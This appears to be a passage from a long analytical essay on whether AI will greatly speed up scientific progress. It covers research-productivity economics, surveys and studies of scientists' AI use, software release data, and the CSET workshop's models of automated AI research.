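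Amodei also leaves the final decision with people. He asks regulators to reform themselves, which would be unnecessary if he expected AI to get past them on its own. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI system even if it could run the economy better. His 2026 essay proposes giving the US government the power to block the release of dangerous AI models. He differs from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in wanting regulators to move much faster on medicines and expecting that they could. The FDA's pilot programme, in which outside experts do more of the preparation, is a small example of how that might work. But National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* explains that the legal standards do not change and the agency still decides whether each trial can go ahead. If AI systems took over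 the experts' work, applications might take days to prepare, but the FDA could still reject them.

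## Are ideas getting harder to find, and could AI researchers make up for it?

Even if regulators approved every treatment quickly, progress would slow once researchers had used up the ideas that are easy to find. Many economists believe ideas have been getting harder to find for decades, and that progress has stayed steady only because the number of researchers keeps growing. If they are right, a sudden increase in research done by AI would speed up progress only temporarily, unless the amount of research kept growing fast.

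### How economists measure research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence. It treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

Research effort in the US economy has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. Each unit of effort now produces less than a twentieth of the productivity growth it did in the 1930s. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which criticises predictions that AI will transform the economy, describes this decline as research productivity halving about every 13 years.

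Computer chips and crops show the same pattern. Under Moore's Law, the density of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for about 50 years. But keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research devoted to them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

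In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured results by gains in life expectancy and again found that research effort had grown much faster than results. Life expectancy is an imperfect measure of medical ideas because people saved from one disease can still die of another.

In this work, ideas are "harder" to find when the same percentage improvement takes more effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, questions whether that is the right standard. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. By that version's figures, it took only 25 times as many researchers. Measured by the density each one added, researchers had become more than a million times as productive.

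Both descriptions are correct, but the relevant one depends on the forecast. Bloom and colleagues' measure suits forecasts of economic growth, which is measured as a percentage. Amodei's forecast starts from a count of major discoveries, about one a year. Researchers in a field could keep making one a year even if each discovery added a smaller percentage to existing knowledge.

### Used-up ideas and the burden of knowledge

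One possible cause is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, which Benjamin Jones calls "fishing out". The other possible cause is what he calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each person can learn a smaller share of it, so researchers specialise more narrowly. In a 2009 paper, he found that as knowledge grows, inventors make their first invention at an older age and work in larger teams.

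AI could greatly ease the burden of knowledge. A single system can draw on chemistry, statistics and medicine together, and copying a trained model takes far less time than educating another scientist. Jones thinks the ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage of AI. He cites GNoME, an AI tool that identifies possible new materials, some of which might have been difficult or expensive for human researchers to find.

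But if a field's easy discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones require larger experiments or more failed attempts, AI researchers will face the same difficulty as human researchers, though they may work through it faster. They could also invent tools that open up new fields, as the microscope did. Human researchers were inventing such tools throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, however, and research productivity still fell. To offset the decline, AI would have to open up new fields faster than people did.

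Nobody has shown how much of the decline comes from each cause, so economists could agree that ideas are getting harder to find and still disagree about how much AI would help.

### Are ideas scarce, or is growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. If a company breeds better seeds but farmers don't plant them, crop yields stay the same and measured research productivity falls. Asterisk uses this example to argue that the real problem may be getting good ideas into use.

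In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched Census records on US firms from 1977 to 2021 to the firms' patents, then measured separately how R&D spending related to patents and how patents related to growth. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D had risen since 1977. This ratio had fallen among companies listed on the stock market, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline.

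More patents would mean little if each were worth less, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents. The text of these patents differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests other inventors built on them. Firms produced about three times as many breakthroughs per R&D dollar as in 1977, according to Asterisk, which relied on a 2025 version of the paper. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken.

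The growth that patents do not explain did weaken. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, for instance because it has become easier to keep rivals from using them. Asterisk cites related research which found that productivity within firms grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

If this explanation is right, both sides of the AI debate could be partly correct. AI researchers could produce many more useful ideas, because good ideas would not be especially scarce. The economy could still respond slowly, because the obstacles would be in how firms compete and adopt new technology.

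Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may both matter more for growth and have become harder to find. Their results also suggest that ideas may not increase in proportion to research. By the mid-2010s, a firm that increased its R&D spending by 1% got about 0.48% more patents. If that held for very large increases, ten times the spending would produce about three times the patents. The estimate is a correlation within firms, so it does not show what a tenfold increase across a whole field would do.

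Other critics accept the decline but question its cause. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average research productivity falls as people less suited to research move into it, and that the fall is temporary. Copies of one AI model would all be equally good, so adding more would not lower the average in this way. The blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on which companies are included, and that including Intel makes the decline look much steeper. Part of the apparent scarcity of ideas might therefore be one company getting worse at research. Nintil does say that used-up ideas are a good explanation for the decline in physics.

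### How quickly would a tenfold increase fade?

A simple formula shows what the decline would mean for a fast forecast:

Growth = effort × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and β (beta) determines how quickly research gets harder as A rises. β equals 1 − φ, where φ is the parameter in Benjamin Jones's model. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β was 3.1 for the US economy from 1930 to 2015, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth from the same research effort to about a ninth of what it was.

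The illustrative calculation below applies this formula but does not come from Bloom and colleagues. It assumes that technology ordinarily improves by 1% a year, which requires research effort to grow by 3.1% a year. AI then multiplies effort by ten overnight, after which effort resumes growing by 3.1% a year. The calculation also assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work, that β stays constant, and that discoveries raise productivity immediately. All growth rates are continuously compounded.

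| Period after the jump | Progress, in ordinary years | Pace at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | 49 | 2.9 times the ordinary pace |
| Second decade | 23 | 1.9 times |
| Third decade | 17 | 1.6 times |

The pace of progress falls from ten times the ordinary rate to five times in less than four years, so the first decade brings about 50 years of progress instead of 100. The world never gets more than about 74 years ahead of where it would have been, even though it does ten times as much research forever.

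To keep the tenfold pace for the whole decade, effort would have to grow by about 31% a year after the jump. By the end, it would be about 220 times its original level.

These results depend on β, which Fort and colleagues question. They object that Bloom and colleagues can always make the formula fit by choosing a different β for each period or industry. If each R&D dollar keeps producing the same number of patents, and every patent is an equal step forward, β is 1. AI could also lower β by removing the burden of knowledge. The table assumes, for illustration, that this would halve β. The figures for chips and crops are based on how fast research effort on them grew in the past.

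| Case | Growth in effort that sustains the ordinary pace | Progress in the first decade after a tenfold jump | Growth in effort that sustains the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1% a year | 72 ordinary years | 10% a year |
| β = 1.55 | 1.6% | 64 | 16% |
| β = 3.1 | 3.1% | 49 | 31% |
| Crop yields | 4.5% to 8% | 32 to 42 | 45% to 79% |
| Computer chips | 6.7% | 35 | 67% |

Depletion therefore removes between about a quarter and two-thirds of the century of progress that ten years at a steady tenfold pace would bring. None of these cases covers biology, which might be easier or harder than the economy as a whole. But even the worst case gives more than 30 years of progress in ten years, so depletion alone does not support a forecast of almost no acceleration.

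Duplicated work would reduce the gain further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follows Bloom and colleagues in assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only about 68%, which lowers the estimate of β to 2.4. A tenfold increase in researchers then brings about 39 years of progress in the first decade. Progress starts at only 5.6 times its usual pace because many of the new researchers repeat what others are doing.

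### Could AI researchers multiply fast enough?

People could hardly increase research effort by 31% a year for a decade, because each new scientist takes many years to train. If AI could fully replace human researchers, AI companies could do it much more easily by adding chips and making their software more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 220-fold in about four and a half years.

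*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates what would happen if AI research effort matched human effort and then grew fivefold each year. Even with β at 2.4 and an allowance for duplicated work, productivity would reach about 50 times its starting level within a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, but research effort would grow much faster than the difficulty.

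*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* similarly argues from history that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them, and that the second effect has usually been stronger. It describes the slowdown of the last 50 years as an exception to a long record of acceleration. But that record doesn't establish that the next increase in effort will be large enough to offset the growing difficulty, particularly if the number of human researchers stops growing.

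The calculation also treats effort as a single quantity, so it leaves out bottlenecks. In the hypothetical laboratory field where half of spending goes to physical work that does not improve, even infinitely good AI raises research effort only fourfold. With β at 3.1, that gives about 29 years of progress in the first decade, and the pace keeps falling afterwards.

Such a field could sustain a tenfold pace only if its laboratories, animals and equipment multiplied along with the AI researchers, or if experiments became much more productive. Growth of 31% a year amounts to a 22-fold expansion over a decade, which is easier to imagine for copies of an AI model than for mouse facilities. In mathematics, more computing power alone might be almost enough.

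Forecasters could therefore agree on β and on the date of autonomous AI but still disagree about whether the speedup would last. Depletion would not prevent a decade of fast progress if AI could replace nearly everything that goes into research and the number of AI researchers kept growing. If people or physical work remained essential, depletion would shrink the initial speedup within a few years.

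AI research might matter even if it never produced a tenfold jump. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* points out that Bloom and colleagues' results suggest present growth can't be maintained if the population of researchers ages and shrinks. AI researchers could make up for that decline. Even a slow forecaster who expected them only to keep progress at its usual pace would be predicting that they would do a lot of research.

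### How much of economic growth comes from research?

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that formal research explains only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. They dispute a common view in the AI industry. Sam Altman, for instance, expects AI to spread throughout the economy but thinks its effect on science may "surpass everything else".

They take private research's contribution from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and base their estimate for public research on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, the two kinds of research add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. That is half of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

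As a check, Erdil and Barnett compare these contributions with investment. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital, such as machines and buildings, and about $1 trillion on private R&D. Capital also contributes about five times as much to growth as private research does. But firms invest according to the profits they expect, and Erdil and Barnett themselves say that most of the benefit of research goes to others. The matching ratios are therefore weak evidence that research has no large hidden benefits.

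The 20% figure also attributes to capital some growth that may depend on research. A company that kept buying more of the same 1988 computers would soon gain very little from them, and much of the investment since then has paid off because the machines improved. In standard growth models, a 1% gain in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by more than 1%, because it makes further investment worthwhile. If labour's share of output is about 60%, research's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67 points, or 35% of labour productivity growth.

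Another objection is that additional AI workers may add more output in research than elsewhere. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. But the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Even if equipment adds 50% to the cost of research, increasing all labour by 1% costs about 13 times as much as increasing R&D by 1%. By these figures, an extra dollar adds more than twice as much output when spent on research as when spent on labour in general.

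This does not refute Erdil and Barnett's main conclusion, because the rest of the economy is so much larger that automating all of it could still add more in total than automating research. But it suggests that society would benefit from using a disproportionate share of the first AI workers for research. It is less clear that companies would do this. Erdil and Barnett expect companies to put most AI systems into ordinary work, where they can keep more of the profits.

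### Why economic growth is not scientific progress

If research's contribution to growth rose tenfold, from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and nothing else changed, labour productivity would grow by about 5.5% a year instead of 1.9%, nearly three times as fast. Someone could therefore accept the 20% figure, expect science to become ten times faster, and still forecast much less than a tenfold acceleration of the economy.

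Some scientific progress hardly appears in productivity statistics. A cure for a cancer that mostly affects retired people could be worth a great deal to them and their families without raising output per worker, and a better theory of dark matter might never raise it. Amodei's essay is largely about outcomes like cures, so his forecast for biology could be right even if research contributes little to measured growth.

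The accounting also does not support Erdil and Barnett's claim that science itself will speed up mainly because AI automates the work around it. It divides up past growth in labour productivity and does not measure medical discoveries.

Erdil and Barnett call their alternative a "general automation explosion", in which dramatic medical or economic progress comes only after several waves of visible disruption. If medicine accelerated tenfold before AI had displaced many ordinary workers, they would be wrong about the order of events, regardless of how much research contributes to growth.

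Broad automation could also help research overcome depletion. Erdil and Barnett think it might make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, or about 20% a year in the United States. If research kept its share of spending and the price of AI labour and laboratory equipment did not rise, research effort would also grow by about 20% a year. With β at 3.1, that would sustain technological progress of about 6.5% a year, compared with 1% in the example. Most of the money would come from automating work other than research.

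## What does scientists' use of AI tools show about the pace of science?

A tenfold jump in research effort is still hypothetical, but scientists have been using language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If these tools were already speeding up science, there should be some sign of it in what scientists produce. The best evidence so far comes from surveys and counts of papers, though it mostly covers AI used to assist scientists rather than to do research on its own.

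### How many scientists use AI?

The table below compares six large surveys. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* describes Chugunova and colleagues' survey of two German research organisations, and Digital Watch's *Most German researchers now use AI* gives the main result. The figures for the publishers Elsevier and Wiley come from Cursor's *Elsevier reports* and Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's survey. Springer Nature published its own results in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), and the journal Nature published its own in *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026).

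| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, June 2024 | 6,215 researchers in Germany | About 80% use AI in their work |
| Elsevier, 2025 | 3,200 researchers worldwide | 58% use AI |
| Wiley, 2025 | More than 2,400 researchers | 62% use AI for research or publication tasks |
| Anthropic, February and March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | More than 80% have tried chatbots for research; 20% have adopted coding agents |
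| Springer Nature, March 2026 | 10,480 researchers in 117 countries | Nearly 50% often use AI to gather information and edit |
| Nature, 2026 | 1,907 researchers in 75 countries, 38% of them in the United States | 25% use AI daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly and 34% never |

The highest figures for AI use come from the questions that define use most loosely. A social scientist who asked a chatbot one question in 2023 counts as having tried it. In the German survey, 44% of researchers had used AI a few times, and the questions covered all kinds of AI, including methods much older than ChatGPT. Regular use is less common. About half of Nature's respondents used AI at least once a week. Springer Nature found that about 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience used AI frequently, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more.

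Even fewer scientists delegate work to AI. A coding agent can write and run a whole analysis, but only one in five of the social scientists had adopted one, and people who use an agent this way usually still choose the question and check the answer. None of these figures measures how many scientists hand over an entire project.

Most scientists use AI for reading and writing. In Elsevier's survey, 61% used it to find recent research, 51% to summarise the literature and 41% to prepare grant applications. Respondents to Springer Nature's survey used it less for reviewing papers, where they are accountable for their judgement.

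All of these surveys could overstate use. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature and Anthropic have a commercial interest in AI for research. Nature advertised its poll on its website, social media and newsletter, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Use is probably growing, since Wiley's figure rose from 45% in 2024 and Elsevier's from a little over a third. But Wiley had only 1,043 respondents in 2024, so part of its increase could come from a change in who answered.

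The surveys are also weak evidence of how much work AI does. If half of all scientists used AI every week and each of those users saved two hours of a 40-hour week, the same research would take only 2.5% less of scientists' time.

Wide adoption does not prove that the tools work well. Nearly 60% of respondents to Nature's survey felt they would fall behind without AI, but only 23% thought it was having a positive effect on research. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane, told the journal that a language model had made one of his projects feasible by extracting data from published articles. It also made mistakes, and he thought the quality of the work had not improved.

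### Do scientists who use AI write more papers?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, noted which words became more common, and flagged later papers by looking for those words in their abstracts. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of that author's AI use, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

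Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). The increase was largest for authors with Asian names working in Asia, at up to 89%, and smaller for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 24% to 46%. This suggests AI helped mainly by making it easier to write in English.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author's output varies around a steady average, and a faulty detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers, so its output averages about 80% of normal. Later months average the normal amount, so output appears to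 rise by 25% after "adoption".

They then repeated the original analysis with flags unrelated to AI. Random flags, and flags for abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", gave increases about as large as the real detector did. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that if AI does cause a burst of papers, random flags will tend to fall within the burst and pick up part of the real effect. They accepted the problem and tried methods that avoid it.

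| Method | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original study, by archive | 36% to 60% |
| Renault and colleagues' replication on arXiv | About 43% |
| The same with the three everyday words | About 45% |
| The same with random flags | About 35% |
| The same with the AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | About 12% |
| Reply: output in early 2024 compared with early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17% to 25% |
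| Reply: comparison group that includes people who adopted AI later | About 7% |

The lower figures in the reply are more credible, but they do not show that AI caused the increase. A scientist with several finished studies to write up has more reason than most to use ChatGPT, and would have published more without it. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that nobody has yet established how much of the link between AI use and output is causal.

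An effect of 7% to 25% would be plausible for a writing assistant. If writing takes a fifth of the time a paper requires and AI halves the writing time, a scientist can produce 11% more papers. Even if AI made writing instant, the gain would be only 25%. The data also end in June 2024, before scientists had agents that could run analyses on their own.

Experiments can avoid the bias that arises when scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a global trial in which randomly chosen authors received AI-written criticism of their manuscripts. They revised their papers substantially and used AI more afterwards. This is good evidence that AI feedback changes papers, but not that it leads to more discoveries.

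*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, should not count as evidence for either forecast. It claimed that a large company had introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams of materials scientists, and that these teams discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The results seemed plausible, and journalists and economists cited them widely, but nobody outside the supposed company could check them. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

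### AI and scientific careers

There is a much longer record of scientists using older kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by Nature, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the common methods, such as neural networks that classify images, predate ChatGPT.

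Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for others.

The gap in output could be large even if AI had no effect, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to use AI in at least one. Suppose three-quarters of scientists write two papers each, the rest write 20, and 0.75% of all papers are marked at random. Scientists with at least one marked paper would average about 16 papers and the others about six, a ratio of 2.6. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

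Their other main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects. They used a model to place papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space, and found that samples of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many teams were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think scientists are using AI where data are plentiful, so questions with little data get less attention.

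The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are a tiny share of the total, so it does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. The effect could matter much more if AI work became common and displaced other work.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to contradict the finding. It reports that AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for combining knowledge in unusual ways. Both results could be right, because if 50 teams each apply a new kind of neural network to the same set of protein structures, every paper may combine knowledge in an unusual way even though all 50 study the same structures.

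### Could more papers slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing papers faster could make science slower. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they argue that progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure. They call this the "production-progress paradox". When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

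They also cite Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity, but they explain the findings differently. They doubt that the main cause is a shortage of easy discoveries, because new tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own. They suspect that overproduction of papers is partly to blame. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they concentrate on work that is already famous, and an unusual idea is more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward long publication lists, which encourages safe projects. If they are right, AI that helps scientists write papers would increase output without removing what is slowing progress.

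The two explanations have opposite implications for AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, science needs more research effort, but if there are too many papers, more effort of the same kind could make matters worse.

A simple example shows when that would happen. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them important, and its scientists together have time to read 1,000. AI then raises output to 1,250 papers, and scientists can't tell in advance which are important. If none of the extra papers is important, they will read only about 80 of the 100 that are. If the extra papers are as good as the old ones, they will still read about 100 important papers, so the field gains nothing from the extra papers. It benefits only if scientists get better at choosing what to read, or if AI reads and uses the papers they don't.

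Choosing which papers to publish may have become harder, because editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

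Errors add to the workload. Even before language models became popular, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool. Peer reviewers rarely look at a study's code, and few scientists have an incentive to correct mistakes later. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, also found higher retraction rates, one of the patterns that need a closer look.

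Narayanan and Kapoor's last concern is that AI might solve problems without helping anyone understand the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston once proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field, though he thought interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and there was little credit left for explaining them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear AI could do the same to other fields, though they accept that understanding matters less where the goal is practical, such as a better weather forecast.

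This argument for slow progress differs from the one in *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, partly because companies lose customers when a product fails. They say that in science, adoption has far outpaced quality control. The high figures in the surveys therefore do not count against their view.

### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the evidence for the paradox is weak. One measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, is not disruptive by that measure, although it won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. Even if papers multiplied while progress slowed, the papers may not have caused the slowdown, and science might have slowed more without them.

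Kusumegi and colleagues also found evidence that AI does not concentrate attention on famous work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, compared with people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models cited more recent work but did not cite famous papers more than before. Hao and colleagues did find more concentration, but mostly among scientists who used AI to analyse data rather than to search the literature.

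A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay opens with AI leaders' predictions of a century of progress in a decade, which are about future systems, but then discusses systems like the language models of July 2025. This is a fair objection to using the essay against Amodei. In particular, the shortage of attention is a shortage of human attention, and millions of autonomous AI scientists could read every paper, rerun its code and follow up the unusual ideas that people had missed.

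But they would also need to judge which papers were worth following up, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want developers to build AI that finds errors in research, and they mention two projects that already try to do this. If such tools become reliable, AI could speed up the evaluation of research as well as its production. Much of this argument therefore depends on research autonomy, or at least on AI that can evaluate research. The concern about human understanding doesn't depend on either, because AI scientists that needed no human help could leave people understanding even less.

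### More code, but few more releases

It is easier to see in software how a gain at one stage shrinks at later ones, because developers record each stage in detail. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

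The study compared three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
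| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

In September 2026, MIT's business school summarised this as a rise of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The team also found that developers published more new apps on four large marketplaces from 2025, but total use of new apps did not rise, and a growing share of them had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered the good ones.

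Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the need for people to still review, test and release the software. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which implies a stronger bottleneck than the elasticity of 0.5 in Benjamin Jones's model of research. If the lower elasticity applied to research tasks, and half of a field's spending went to tasks that AI could not improve, the maximum speedup would fall from 4 times to about 2.5 times. A tenfold speedup would require less than about 18% of spending to go to such tasks, compared with 32% in Jones's model.

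The comparison with science is loose. A commit resembles a finished analysis and a release resembles a paper, but a release can be a small update or a major new product, and the study could not measure quality directly. It also left out software that companies write for their own use. App use might hardly rise even if apps improved greatly, because people have limited time to spend on their phones, whereas a cure for a disease does not compete for their attention.

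The study is also a poor test of autonomy. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the team calculated no effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% comes from autocomplete and interactive agents, both of which work with a person. The study therefore shows how much people slow the process while they are involved, but not what would happen without them.

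### What would tell the two forecasts apart?

Slow forecasters can read these results as confirmation. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Amodei's forecast and compares current hopes for AI to the productivity paradox, the long delay between companies' spending on computers and any visible rise in productivity. Fast forecasters can reply that they never expected much from AI that assists people, because the large gains begin once it can work alone.

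Both readings are reasonable because both forecasts predict roughly what has happened so far. Suppose AI now does 15% of the work in a typical research project instantly, and people do the rest as before. By Amdahl's law, research would then go about 18% faster. Someone who expects a tenfold speedup once AI can do nearly everything would predict 18% today, and so would someone who thinks AI will never do much more than it does now. We couldn't tell which of them is right from a survey in which 95% of scientists used AI, or from another 20% rise in the number of papers.

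The forecasts differ about what happens as AI takes over the later stages of a process. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With interactive agents added, commits were up by about 140% and releases by about 30%. In both cases the increase in releases was about a quarter of the increase in commits, so the more capable tools did not narrow the gap. Someone who forecasts fast progress should expect the gap to narrow sharply once agents can review, test and release software themselves. If it stays the same, the obstacle is probably something other than a lack of autonomy, such as the time users need to find and trust new products.

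Science could provide a similar test. The forecasts in the table are inferences from each side's arguments, not predictions that either side has published.

| What to observe | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups in computational fields that give reliable agents whole projects | Several times as many confirmed findings as groups that use AI as an assistant | Somewhat more findings, with checking and review now the limit |
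| Time that journals need to find serious errors in papers | Falls, because AI does most of the checking | Rises with the number of papers |
| Major discoveries in biology in the five years after powerful AI arrives | About 50 | About six |
| AI-written proofs in mathematics | Other researchers, human or AI, soon build on them | Many go unread and unused |

The figure of 50 comes from applying Amodei's tenfold speedup to his estimate of one major discovery a year, and the figure of six assumes a 1.2-fold speedup. A gap that large would be obvious despite disputes about what counts as major, but recognition can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Matt Clancy's analysis, which found that by 2015, only half of Nobel-winning discoveries had been published in the previous 20 years. The number of laboratories that adopt a new technique within two years would be a faster measure than prizes.

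A fair comparison would require both sides to agree beforehand on which AI system counts as autonomous and how long to wait. Otherwise a fast forecaster could explain any disappointing result by saying that the AI was not yet autonomous enough. A slow forecaster could also discount any success because its wider effects had not yet arrived.

The mathematics test could begin first, because OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 need no laboratory or clinical trial, and software has already checked many of the proofs. If mathematicians and AI systems use those results to prove many more theorems within a few years, it would be hard to argue that producing papers faster only adds to the number that go unread. If almost nobody uses them, AI will have done on a much larger scale what Thurston did to the study of foliations.

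## What have structured debates and forecasting surveys found?

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get forecasters to say in advance what they expect and what would change their minds, both by bringing people from the two camps together and by asking large panels of experts for numerical forecasts.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the use of AI in AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), says that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected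 slower progress that would level off much earlier.

The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four models.

| Model | What AI takes over | What limits progress | Pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, and finally all of it | Nothing for long | The boost grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times |
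| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | Each advance is too small to bring about the next | Levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work, such as coding and running experiments | Work that AI cannot do, such as devising new research programmes | Manageable |
| Expanding pie | One kind of work after another | New kinds of work that only people can do | Possibly very rapid |

If both groups became certain that AI would take over all AI research, they would have to give up the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models, because people remain essential in both models. They could still disagree about whether progress would explode or fizzle, which depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. The expanding pie model also allows very rapid progress while people remain central, so someone can forecast fairly fast progress without assuming autonomy.

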